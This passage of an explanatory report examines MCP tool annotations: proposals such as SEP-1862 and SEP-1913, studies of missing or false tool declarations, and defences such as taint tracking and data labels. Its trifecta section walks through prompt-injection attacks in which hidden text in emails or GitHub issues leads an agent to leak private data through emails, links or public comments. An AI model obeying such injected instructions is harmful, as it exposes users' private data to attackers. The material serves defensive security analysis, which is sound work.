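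The main objection came from Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, who wrote of an early draft that he couldn't see exactly how a client would behave differently if it received these annotations. The objection is fair, since every extra field is more work for developers and another chance to make a mistake. But it is probably less of a problem for governance than for user prompts. An administrator deciding whether to allow a tool may want to know that it handles payroll data, even if the client never changes its behaviour during a call.

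Three smaller proposals would each add a single hint: `unsafeOutputHint` (SEP-1561), `secretHint` (SEP-1560) and `trustedHint` (SEP-1487). Judging by their names, the first two address the gaps described above by marking tools whose output may endanger the model and tools that handle secrets. SEP-2417 concerns preferences about models. SEP-1913 would add annotations for trust and sensitivity, and SEP-1862 would let a client check a call before making it.

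None of these proposals has been adopted. In March 2026, SEP-1984 and SEP-1913 were drafts, a status that requires a sponsor, while the three single-hint proposals were still listed as "proposal". The Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* index of May 2026 lists 36 accepted or final proposals, and none is about tool behaviour. An earlier idea, `taskHint`, got into the protocol, but as a separate field about how a tool runs, because the maintainers didn't consider it a description of behaviour.

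In April 2026, the project chartered an interest group to look at the proposals together. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, who also wrote SEP-1913, lead the group, which can only make recommendations. The charter leaves open whether MCP needs a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary that others can extend. It also leaves open whether annotations should be able to change from one call to the next, and whether they belong on tool results as well as tool definitions.

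### The July 2026 specification and after

The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 is the largest revision in some time, but it left the hints in tool annotations unchanged. Its *Key Changes* list covers everything significant since November 2025 and doesn't mention these annotations.

Two of the changes affect how clients and companies can control tools. Calls to remote servers must now include the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement explains that gateways, which sit between a company's clients and outside servers, can then authorise calls without reading the body. A company could therefore block `delete_mail` by name, regardless of its hints. Developers can also mark arguments to be copied into headers, but the specification tells them not to mark passwords, keys or personal data, because intermediaries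 can see headers. This is one of the few rules for tool definitions that address sensitive data.

The other change makes it easier for a server to pause in the middle of a call and ask the user a question. `delete_mail` could reply that it needs confirmation before it permanently erases a message, and the client would repeat the call with the user's answer attached. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, said the company would use this before running a query that deletes data. The question can be much more specific than a hint, because the server can identify the message to be deleted. But this protection depends entirely on the server, and a malicious one would not send the question.

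Further changes to the hints don't seem imminent. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers updated the project's roadmap in November 2026, and its item on annotations refers to those that record the audience and priority of content. Most developers haven't adopted these annotations, and the maintainers are considering whether to drop them. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard. Each existing proposal also now needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before its next formal review, so an interest group's support is not enough.

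The next Model Context Protocol specification is due on 30 March 2027. Under the project's new timetable, proposals must be final by mid-January to be included.

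## How often are the declarations missing or wrong?

Under MCP's defaults, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may delete things. That assumption would apply to most tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 servers that started and completed the protocol's opening exchange offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations.

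Developers seem to annotate either every tool on a server or none. Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. If developers were struggling to annotate particular tools, some servers would probably have a mixture. It seems more likely that many developers don't know about the annotations or see no use for them, so a reminder in the development kit might help more than clearer definitions.

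Annotations are missing less often in samples of well-known servers. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, 16 started, and 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations.

The fields a model needs to call a tool were missing or wrong much less often. None of the 2,766 tools had a serious error in its input schema, and only seven lacked a description.

The random sample includes only servers that run on the user's own machine and come as npm packages, which made up about 31% of the registry in August 2026. Servers available only remotely made up about half, and their developers may annotate tools differently. Afsar measured whether annotations were present, not whether they were true, so a `delete_mail` tool marked read-only would count as annotated.

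### Comparing the hints with the code

No published study appears to have checked all four MCP hints against what tools do. The closest, *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), looked for destructive tools in 1,000 code repositories from the registry. It counted tools as destructive if they could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Simple rules flagged candidates, and two language models then read the code of a sample. A separate check of 40 repositories showed that the rules had missed 83% of the destructive tools, so the researchers adjusted their estimates to include them.

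An estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server. That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88%. Another 20% had the annotation but no confirmation step on the server.

Some destructive tools were annotated as safe. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every client asked the user before running any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Among the destructive tools that the rules had flagged, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of tool-client pairs, because it was annotated as safe and its server didn't request approval either. Including the destructive tools that the rules had missed, the figure was at least 10.6%.

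These figures cover more than false hints, because the researchers define "destructive" more broadly than MCP does. A `send_mail` tool correctly marked non-destructive under MCP's definition would count here as a destructive tool marked safe. The user is equally unprotected either way, but a developer can fix only a false hint. When a correct hint hides a serious effect, the vocabulary has to change.

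If clients followed the cautious rule, missing annotations would also lead them to ask the user about many tools that can't do lasting damage. For tools that the rules had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairings in which an application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Developers currently gain little by annotating a tool as destructive. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 popular open-source clients and agent development kits handle a tool call by default. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing. Most of these never asked the user to confirm a call, while some asked every time. A developer who tests a tool in one of the 39 won't notice that its destructive hint is missing or false.

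### When the description doesn't match the code

More is known about the accuracy of free-text descriptions. The Fudan University researchers behind *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* compared descriptions with source code on a large scale. They call a tool inconsistent under this condition:

inconsistent = (claimed function ≠ actual function) or (actual effects ⊄ disclosed effects)

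The symbol ⊄ means "are not all among". A tool fails if it does more or less than its description claims, where the description includes the tool's name and input schema as well as its text. But disclosing an effect that never happens does not break the rule on effects.

The researchers divided inconsistencies into seven subtypes. The examples below are all real tools from their sample.

| Subtype | What the description claims | What the code does |
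|---|---|---|
| Misclaimed function | Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Overclaimed function | Asks for the user's approval before placing a trading order | Places the order immediately |
| Undeclared function | Repeats a message | Also returns a secret key |
| Ambiguous function | Processes "some data" | Puts two values into a fixed sentence |
| Undeclared resource use | Returns the text of a document | Also leaves files that can pile up on the disk |
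| Undeclared change of state | Saves program code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Undeclared data leak | Converts a PDF on the user's computer | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

To find such cases, the researchers built a program called DCIChecker, which reads code without running it. For each tool, it collects the function that carries out the call, the helper functions up to three steps away, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then gives the tool's description and this code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks separately whether they are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the model receives both arguments and makes a final decision.

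The researchers tested this method on 400 real tools they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the checker finds.

| Question put to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Are they consistent? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Are they inconsistent? | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with a final decision | 96.0% | 97.5% |

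The wording of the question alone made a large difference to the results. When asked whether the description and code were consistent, the model missed more than half of the inconsistencies. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found them all, but about a fifth of its reports were false. Anyone who uses a language model to check manifests is likely to have the same problem.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent. The researchers' summary reports this as 9.93% of the 19,200 tools they extracted from 2,214 Python servers, but 2,170 of those tools had no description to check. Among the remaining 17,030, the rate is 11.20%. At least one inconsistent tool appeared in 35% of the servers.

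The true rate may be somewhat higher, because DCIChecker's recall of 97.5% was measured on 400 tools, half of which it had judged inconsistent and half consistent. In the full set, consistent verdicts outnumber inconsistent ones by about eight to one, so a small error rate among them lowers recall more. The reviewers found that five of the 200 tools judged consistent, or 2.5%, were actually inconsistent. If the same share of all 15,123 consistent verdicts was wrong, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools. Its recall would then be about 83%, and the true rate of inconsistency about 13% of the tools with descriptions, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

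These inconsistencies vary greatly in seriousness. Overclaimed functions are the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Many probably just waste an agent's time, as when a tool is described as searching cloud storage but searches only local files. But an overclaim is dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. A client that relied on the trading tool's description might skip its own confirmation prompt because the tool was supposed to provide one.

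Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, nearly 3% of those with descriptions. The researchers counted each tool under one main subtype, but some tools have several problems. The PDF converter, for example, overstates how much it processes locally and also leaks data. The number of tools with undeclared side effects is therefore probably higher than 470.

This study covers only Python servers with available source code. It does not show how accurate the descriptions are for closed, remotely hosted tools, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

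### Skills that can do more than they list

The pattern is similar for skills, though their declarations mean something different. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. They used a language model to assess what each skill could do, based on its instructions, scripts and other files. Half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, 31% to send data over the network, and 13% to access passwords or other credentials.

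Of the 6,061 skills whose frontmatter the researchers could read, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools under `allowed-tools`. The researchers compared those lists with the files on five kinds of access that both could express. They left out credentials because the format has no machine-checkable term for them.

| Comparison of the list with the files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The list matches | 166 | 22% |
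| The list only leaves access out | 300 | 39% |
| The list only includes access that the skill doesn't seem to need | 147 | 19% |
| The list does both | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 skills (59%) did not declare something their files could do, most often running shell commands or using the network. With Android's enforced permissions, the usual mistake is instead to declare permissions the app doesn't use.

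Because `allowed-tools` only pre-approves tools, a list that omits one isn't necessarily false. Unnecessary entries, which appeared in 304 of the lists, are arguably worse for the user because they remove prompts for access that the skill doesn't need.

Pandey and colleagues also had an agent run nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. Of the skills with a list, 91 used at least one of the five kinds of access, and 54 of these used a kind that their list omitted. This is weak evidence about the skills themselves. Most ran only once, with no comparison run without the skill, so some of the activity may have come from the agent. A single run also exercises only part of a skill, so it could have missed other undeclared access.

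The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the researchers work, and no outside party has evaluated it. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but the low number of declarations doesn't depend on the scanner's assessments.

Requiring more authors to fill in the field might not make it more accurate. Authors on ClawHub declared tools nearly twice as often as those on skillsmp (17.7% versus 9.9%), but 88% of their lists were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The study doesn't explain the difference, and a few prolific publishers could account for part of it.

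### Changes after publication

A declaration can also be accurate when a developer publishes it and become false later. The official registry is little help in detecting this because its entries don't list a server's tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records the registry held in August 2026. If `search_mail` began to delete messages, its server's registry entry could stay the same.

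Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the registry's entries for 89 days, from the end of April to the end of July 2026. The descriptions in this study are summaries of whole servers, limited to 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that a model reads. About 3.3% of them changed within 30 days, while 11.9% of entries had a change to any part, including the version number.

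Three-quarters of the entries never changed, while the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. New servers changed more often than older ones. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers.

Kraishan looked at a longer period and only at servers with more than one published version. Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed their description, packages or web address between versions, and 40.6% had at least one change that left the identifiers alone, such as a rewritten description. The 51.1% rate is much higher than Bharti's partly because Kraishan excluded servers with a single version, which can't count as changed. The changed servers make up about 21% of the whole registry.

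The most worrying changes involved 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host while keeping their registry name. The protocol doesn't notify existing clients of such a move. Many of their developers may just have switched hosting companies, but the registry would look the same if someone had taken over a trusted mail integration and sent its users' queries to a new machine.

None of these figures measures how often declarations are false. A rewritten description may correct an old mistake, and the three-quarters of entries that stayed the same could include many that are outdated because the code changed. Registry data suggests this because servers tend to add tools. Among 861 servers that stated their number of tools in the registry, Bharti recorded 248 increases and 17 decreases. An administrator who approved a mail integration when it could only search may not know that it can now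 send and delete messages.

### Carelessness, drift and lying

If `delete_mail` is marked read-only, the developer may have made a mistake, failed to update an old hint, or meant to deceive. The client's precautions are the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

Carelessness seems to explain many of the problems. MCP's Python development kit can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, and the Fudan researchers think some developers don't realise this. If they leave out the comment, the tool has no description. *From Docs to Descriptions* reports that 3,449 of 10,831 servers gave a wrong meaning for at least one parameter and 3,093 failed to describe what a tool returns. Few developers would have a motive to lie about such things. In the Fudan study, 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, and tools on the same server often had the same kind of problem,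 which suggests copied templates and shared habits.

Careless developers aren't trying to hide anything, so fairly simple measures could work. The development kit could block publication of a tool with blank fields, include closed questions about the tool's effects, or generate draft answers from the code for the developer to correct.

These measures would not prevent drift, because answers that are correct at publication can become wrong later. A declaration needs to name the version of the code it describes, and someone has to review it when that code changes. The share of the inconsistency that comes from drift is unknown, because the Fudan researchers looked at one version of each server and couldn't tell outdated descriptions from ones that were never right.

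Deliberately false declarations are the hardest to measure. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers and scanned some of them for misleading descriptions and exploitable code. They found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions, but 18 out of 67,057 would understate the rate because they scanned only part of the collection. For skills, Pandey and colleagues judged 5.4% of listings malicious or suspicious, but about a third of the listings with signs of a threat were hacking tools openly published as such.

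Low counts are only mildly reassuring, because someone skilled at deception would write a description that looks ordinary. Developers also have a commercial reason to embellish. In an experiment reported in *From Docs to Descriptions*, models choosing among equivalent servers picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The models couldn't see the code, so a server with a well-written false description might be chosen just as often.

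More detailed forms won't stop a dishonest developer, who can fill them in convincingly. The client needs evidence from someone else, such as a reviewer who has read the code or a mail provider that refuses to delete messages. A registry also needs to tell liars from developers who made a mistake, so that it can remove the liars and help the others. Past versions of the code can show whether a false hint was once true. If it never was, the developer's response to a correction may be the best evidence available.

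## Can a label on one tool capture risk that depends on its arguments and on other tools?

Even an honest, up-to-date label can mislead. What a call does depends on its arguments, which the developer can't know in advance, and some harms happen only when an agent uses several tools together.

### When the effect depends on the arguments

Suppose the developer of the mail integration merges its three tools into one, `manage_mail`, with an `action` argument that can be "search", "send" or "delete". The label has to cover the worst case, so the developer must mark the tool as destructive even if nearly every call is a search. According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), Copilot in the code editor VS Code asks for confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only, and Claude Code runs such tools one at a time instead of in parallel. A Copilot user would therefore have to confirm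 every `manage_mail` search.

The simplest remedy is to keep the tools separate, as gyorgy recommends in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*. Separate tools work well when the argument selects an action, but less well when the risk depends on a value, such as the recipient of an email. `send_mail` is almost harmless if the recipient is the user's own address, but no developer can write a separate tool for every recipient.

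OAuth scopes have the same weakness. Sam Morrow of GitHub wanted GitHub's MCP server to read public repositories without the `repo` scope and to request that scope only for private ones. But the server can attach only one scope requirement to a tool. If he leaves the requirement out, the server can't request the scope when a call turns out to need a private repository. If he includes it, people who want only public data must also give the server access to their private code. Splitting the tool wouldn't fully solve this, because the client may not be able to determine whether a repository is private until it calls the server.

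### Asking the server about one call

Morrow's proposed solution is *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), which would let a client ask the server for the labels of one particular call. The tool list would still give the worst case, along with a sign that the server can be more specific. When the model asks to search the mailbox, the client would first send this request:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
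  "params": {
    "name": "manage_mail",
    "arguments": { "action": "search", "query": "plumber invoice" }
  }
}
```

The server would reply with the tool's whole definition, in which the labels fit those arguments. Without the description and schema, the reply might be:

```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "manage_mail",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "destructiveHint": false }
  }
}
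```

The client could then run the search without prompting the user. If the model called the tool to delete a message, the reply would keep the destructive label and the client would prompt the user.

An early version returned only the annotations. Another contributor pointed out that MCP might then end up with separate checks for annotations, scopes and costs, so Morrow changed the reply to a full definition that could later hold all three. For now, the proposal covers only annotations. The draft sketches how a server could indicate that a public repository needs no authorisation and a private one needs the `repo` scope, but leaves this to future work.

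Connor Peet of Microsoft pointed out a drawback of returning the whole definition, which includes the input schema. If the schema in the reply differs from the one in the tool list, the arguments the model has just written may no longer be valid.

Each check also adds a delay. Under the draft, servers should answer within milliseconds, but a remote server's reply still has to cross the network. If a check took 50 milliseconds, an agent that made 40 calls would take two seconds longer, which most users would accept in exchange for fewer prompts. Clients could skip the check when the answer wouldn't change anything, such as when the user has turned off confirmations. If the server doesn't answer, the client can fall back on the worst-case label.

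Trust is a bigger problem. As gyorgy points out, a server that gives false information in its tool list can do so just as easily in its reply to `tools/resolve`. Like any hint that a tool is safe, the reply is useful only if it comes from a server that the client trusts.

The check also sends the arguments to the server before the user has approved the call. For `send_mail`, these include the full text of the message, so a dishonest server would have it before the client showed its prompt. Clients would be wise to use the check only with servers they would trust with the arguments anyway.

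SEP-1862 gained a sponsor in January 2026 and became a draft in February. The Model Context Protocol interest group's charter still listed it as a draft, and the July 2026 specification did not include it.

### The lethal trifecta

Even a label for a single call covers only one tool, and some risks come from combining tools. In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent with all three can follow it, read the private data and send it to the attacker.

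Suppose a user adds a web reader, `read_page`, to `search_mail` and `send_mail`. `search_mail` and either of the other two tools are enough to supply all three parts of the trifecta: private data, untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Anyone can send text to the mailbox, so `search_mail` can return untrusted text as well as private data. Both other tools can send data out, `send_mail` in an email and `read_page` in the address of the page it requests.

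| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_page` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `send_mail` | No | No | Yes |

The combinations are therefore more dangerous than they first appear:

| Tools available | Missing part | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` and `send_mail` | None | Yes |
| `search_mail` and `read_page` | None | Yes |
| `read_page` and `send_mail` | Private data | No |
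| All three | None | Yes |

In the second row, an email might contain an instruction for the assistant to open a page whose address ends in the user's account number, so an administrator who blocked only `send_mail` would not prevent the leak.

Something other than a tool can also supply the part missing from a combination that looks safe. The user might paste a contract into the conversation, which supplies the private data for the third row. A client that displays links to any website can let private data out, because the model can write the data into a link. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends treating such links as public channels unless someone has approved the site.

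All three parts can come from one developer's server, as in an attack Microsoft describes on coding assistants connected to GitHub's MCP server. A stranger posts an issue (a public bug report or request) on a public repository and asks for information from a private one. An assistant with access to both repositories can copy the private information into a public comment.

No developer can label a tool for every set of tools that a user might install beside it, because *n* tools can form 2ⁿ − 1 different combinations. But the client doesn't need a label for each combination. If L(t) is the set of parts that tool t supplies, the trifecta is complete when

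L(t₁) ∪ L(t₂) ∪ … ∪ L(tₙ) = {private data, untrusted content, way out}

Three yes-or-no answers per tool are enough for this check. One tool's label can't describe the risk of combining it with other tools, but the client can work out that risk from the facts in each tool's label.

MCP's four hints don't provide these answers, because none covers private data and `openWorldHint` combines the other two parts. Dumbris reports a March 2026 discussion of adding a `sensitiveHint` for tools that read sensitive data and an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out. With these and a hint for untrusted content, a client would have all three answers.

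The trifecta covers only data theft. Hidden text can cause an assistant to call `delete_mail`, and this attack requires neither private data nor a way to send it out. Data can also leak without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for cases in which an agent faithfully doing its task carries credentials from one place to another, using permissions that look harmless separately. A client therefore also needs rules for destructive actions and accidental sharing.

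### Tracking what the model has read

The check on installed tools shows what could go wrong, but it would flag every conversation in which the mail integration is available. A client can be more selective by tracking what has actually happened:

1. It starts each conversation with two marks, "untrusted" and "private", both off.
2. After each tool call, it turns on the marks that apply to the result before the model reads it.
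3. Before any call that can send data out, it checks the marks. If both are on, it blocks the call or asks the user.

Under this rule, an assistant that has read only a public web page can still send email freely. A stricter version, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers quote from a comment on Willison's newsletter, restricts sending once the assistant has read any untrusted content. This is safer if the user's own messages contain private details, but it prompts the user more often.

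The client has to keep the marks itself. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification removed sessions, so a server receives each call separately and has no record of what the model has read elsewhere. The client should also keep the marks after the conversation ends if any of its contents are saved. If an assistant saves a note after reading a malicious email and opens the note the next day, a client that had reset its marks would treat the attacker's text as trusted.

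### SEP-1913's labels on data

SEP-1913 would standardise this kind of tracking by labelling the data that passes through tools. Servers would attach labels to their results, and clients would attach labels to later requests. The commit message for an early version, which appears in the *SEP-1862* discussion, lists five labels for results: `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint`, `openWorldHint`, `maliciousActivityHint` and `attribution`. According to gyorgy, `sensitiveHint` can be low, medium or high. `attribution` records where the data came from.

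Dumbris summarises three rules for combining labels. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. A yes-or-no label stays on once any result turns it on. Attribution keeps the old sources when new ones are added.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find an accountant's address online, forward the plumber's invoice and check a tax deadline before sending it. The trace below leaves out `maliciousActivityHint`, which stays off throughout.

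| Step | Labels on the result | Labels on the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_page` opens the accountant's website | Low sensitivity, open world, source: website | Low sensitivity, open world, source: website |
| `search_mail` finds the invoice | Medium sensitivity, private, open world, source: mailbox | Medium sensitivity, private, open world, sources: website, mailbox |
| `read_page` opens a tax authority's website | Low sensitivity, open world, source: tax authority | Medium sensitivity, private, open world, sources: all three |
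| The model requests `send_mail` | None yet | The client attaches the session's labels to the request |

A client with the rule "never send private data to an open-world tool without asking" would now stop and ask. Reading a harmless page in the third step doesn't reset the labels, because the invoice is still in the model's input. This caution is necessary because the client can't determine which text led the model to write its next request.

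The proposal also allows a label on each item in a mixed result, such as a search that returns nine messages from colleagues and one from a stranger. This helps only if the client withholds the stranger's message, because once the model reads it, the open-world label applies to everything that follows.

Contributors were still changing the vocabulary in 2026. kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a prototype development kit for SEP-1913, has labels for kinds of data, such as medical records, financial data and credentials. Naming the kind of data avoids having to grade its sensitivity. The kit also has labels for where data comes from and goes, and for how severe the outcome of a call could be. Both SEP-1913 and SEP-1862 were still drafts in the Model Context Protocol charter of April 2026.

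### Labels that list who may read the data

A label of high, medium or low can't express that a message is fine to send to one person but not to another. Microsoft has built prototypes in which a label can list the people allowed to read the data. If the model combines two sources, only people who could read both may receive the result without further approval.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an assistant to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the model has read both, the calculation is:

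{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant can't send its reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he would appear in both sets and the assistant could send the reply automatically. The approval requirement catches an accidental leak that involves no attack on the system.

MCP carries these labels in its `_meta` fields. GitHub's server can already label its results if the user turns the feature on. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Treating all private content as trusted is a simplification, because an employee might paste a stranger's bug report into a private repository. An experimental feature of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool tracks the labels and checks them before some calls to GitHub's server, but it doesn't yet cover every tool or work with other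 servers.

### Does every session end up marked?

The main practical objection to tracking is that the marks would nearly always be on. A mailbox contains both private correspondence and strangers' text, so a single call to `search_mail` turns on both marks. Code repositories are similar. In *Add open world hints for tools*, omgitsads proposed marking almost every read-only tool on GitHub's server as open-world, because the results nearly always include something a user wrote. Tools without annotations, which were a majority in Afsar's random sample, also count as open-world.

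This does limited damage because a marked session restricts only calls that send data out. An assistant that reads thirty messages and sends one would prompt the user once. But in a client that already asks before every email, the marks would barely change the number of prompts. Tracking is most useful in a client that would otherwise let the agent send without asking.

More precise labels also help. GitHub's server labels each result by the repository it came from, so a session that reads only private repositories can remain trusted. A fixed open-world label on the tool would have marked the session as untrusted immediately.

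Another option is to keep untrusted text away from the model that calls tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, can store such text in a variable and have a second, "quarantined" model process it for the main model. To get the amount on the plumber's invoice, the main model would send a query to the second model, and the system could accept only a number in reply, which would block a hidden instruction to forward ten invoices. An attacker could still supply a false amount, and the method doesn't suit tasks in which the main model needs the full text, such as answering a long letter.

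### False labels, shell tools and the meaning of "external"

If a dishonest server labels a stranger's text as trusted, tracking doesn't set the mark, and later checks pass. Microsoft describes its system as deterministic, which is true of the checks, but the protection still depends on correct labels.

A client can reduce this dependence by choosing cautious labels itself. Microsoft suggests labeling the results of open-world tools as untrusted and the results of tools that require a login as private. A server could still avoid the untrusted label by falsely claiming that a tool is closed-world, so that claim too is worth accepting only from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that imperfect hints can be acceptable if the client compares them with other signals.

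A shell tool is harder to handle because it runs any command the model writes. It can read private files, download a web page and upload data, so it supplies the whole trifecta on its own. The maintainers mention a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. They regard the code tool as the crucial link and note that it is just as dangerous when built into the client. The client's own tools therefore need labels too.

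SEP-1862 would help little here, because a server can't reliably predict what a command will do when that command may download and run another program. Limiting what the shell can reach is more promising. A shell in a sandbox with no network access can't send data out directly, and the client can label it accordingly.

The meaning of "external" varies from one installation to another. A message to a company chat channel leaves the user's computer, but it may stay inside the company or reach a guest from a supplier. The developer of the chat tool can't know which. When the tool is called, one of Microsoft's prototypes looks up the channel's members and compares them with the people allowed to read the message. If any members aren't allowed to read it, the prototype asks the user a question that names them.

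The example policy applies this check only if untrusted content has entered the session. Otherwise it allows the message no matter who is on the channel, so it stops a prompt injection but not a model's own mistake in a trusted session. For each tool on a new server, someone must also describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels on, and write or choose a policy.

### Evidence of benefit

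No published test appears to measure how much either proposal would help in ordinary use. The prototype kit for SEP-1913 comes with six sets of automated tests, a mock healthcare server with eight labelled tools and a demonstration of preventing a leak between agents. These check that the code follows the rules, but don't measure how many attacks it would stop on realistic tasks or how often it would interrupt legitimate work. Microsoft says its earlier research showed less need for human approval, but gives no success rates for the new prototypes.

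In Iyer and Babu's experiment, the filter let attacks through once injected text could set its authorisation variables. Session marks would probably fail in the same way if the model could clear them, so the client has to store them where the model can't write. To measure the benefit of tracking, researchers would need to run the same tasks and attacks with and without the labels, and count the leaks, the failed tasks and the questions put to the user.

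## How can a declaration be checked and enforced?

Tracking protects users only if the labels it relies on are true. Suppose the developer of the mail integration declares that `search_mail` only reads. Other people can test or enforce that claim at four points in the tool's lifecycle.

| Stage | False declaration it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication: compare the manifest with the code | The code of `search_mail` deletes messages | Code that the reviewer can't see, or that changes later |
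| At installation: check a signature and fix the version | Someone replaces the approved description or code | A declaration that was false from the start |
| At run time: block whatever the tool didn't declare | `search_mail` tries to delete a message | Harmful use of a declared permission |
| Afterwards: compare logs with the manifest | The mail provider's log shows deletions | Anything that nobody logged |

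### Checking the code before publication

A reviewer who has the source code can compare what a tool claims to do with what it does. DCIChecker did this for Python servers, and about 96% of its alarms on labelled test tools were correct. More general security scanners have done much worse.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) reportedly found in *Rethinking MCP Security* that manual validation confirmed fewer than half of the scanner alerts they sampled. In Kraishan's census of the registry, a single reviewer checked 294 of the scanner's alerts and judged 56% correct. The sample included 42 alerts from each class, however common the class was, and undecidable cases counted as false alarms. The share of correct alerts in the full set could therefore be higher or lower.

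Some false alarms come from treating a normal capability as a threat. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that, in a comparison on 260 servers, one scanner often took ordinary file access as evidence of compromise. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 11 skills had a "critical" alert. Eight of the 11 named a credential in their own header, which fits a known false alarm in which a skill is flagged for reading its own key to call its own service.

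Scanners also miss real problems, especially if they read only the manifest. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in offline mode on 1,907 sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its alerts were no better than chance. It missed injected instructions that attackers had reworded, and it couldn't detect changes that affected only the code.

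Different scanners rarely flag the same skills. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skill listings. Of the 24,148 listings flagged by at least one scanner, all three flagged only 446. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners check for different things. But a "passed" badge means little unless users know which scanner awarded it and how often that scanner is wrong.

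A more promising method is to run the server to confirm what the code analysis suggests. VIPER-MCP does this and raised no false alarms on the benign servers in its comparison, but it missed types of vulnerability that it didn't model, such as SQL injection.

### Testing which files a tool can reach

A description can be correct about a tool's purpose but understate what the tool can access. A server on the user's computer usually runs with all the user's file permissions. When the user approves a call, the client lets it run but doesn't limit which files the server can open.

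Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for tools that an attacker could steer to files outside their proper scope. Their condition for a violation is:

Reach(t) ⊈ B(t, d)

Reach(t) is every file that tool t can read or write when an attacker influences its arguments. B(t, d) is the access that the tool's name, description and schema justify in installation d. The symbol ⊈ means "is not contained in".

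MCP tools don't declare B, so the researchers' system, MCP-FSD, has to infer it:

1. It reads the server's launch settings for signs of the intended folder, such as a working directory.
2. It finds the arguments in the tool's schema that hold file paths.
3. A language model drafts a list of permitted locations from these facts and the tool's description.
4. The system adds files that the server needs in order to run, such as code libraries.
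5. It divides the list into locations that the tool may change and locations that it may only read.

The system then plants a fake credential outside the permitted locations and a harmless file inside them. It tests the tool three times. An attack without a sandbox must expose the credential, an ordinary call inside the sandbox must work, and the same attack inside the sandbox must fail.

Anthropic's Git server had the kind of fault this can find. Its `git_add` tool, which prepares files for inclusion in a code repository, accepted a file from outside the repository, and a later call to show the pending changes revealed the file's contents. Each call looked like normal use of Git. Anthropic has fixed this fault and a related one in `git_init`, which another researcher had reported first.

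Huang, Tang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and sorted 4,806 of them by function. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could apparently access files even though they belonged to another category. Such a mismatch is only a reason to look closer, because a memory server may need to save files. Source code analysis flagged possible faults in how 2,818 of 4,292 servers handle paths. Tests on selected candidates confirmed 150 violations.

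The 150 confirmed cases can't be turned into a rate for all servers, because the researchers counted tools with their inferred limits rather than whole servers, and tested only candidates that looked likely to reveal a file. The sandbox stopped all 150 attacks, but that doesn't measure how well sandboxes work, because a case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped it.

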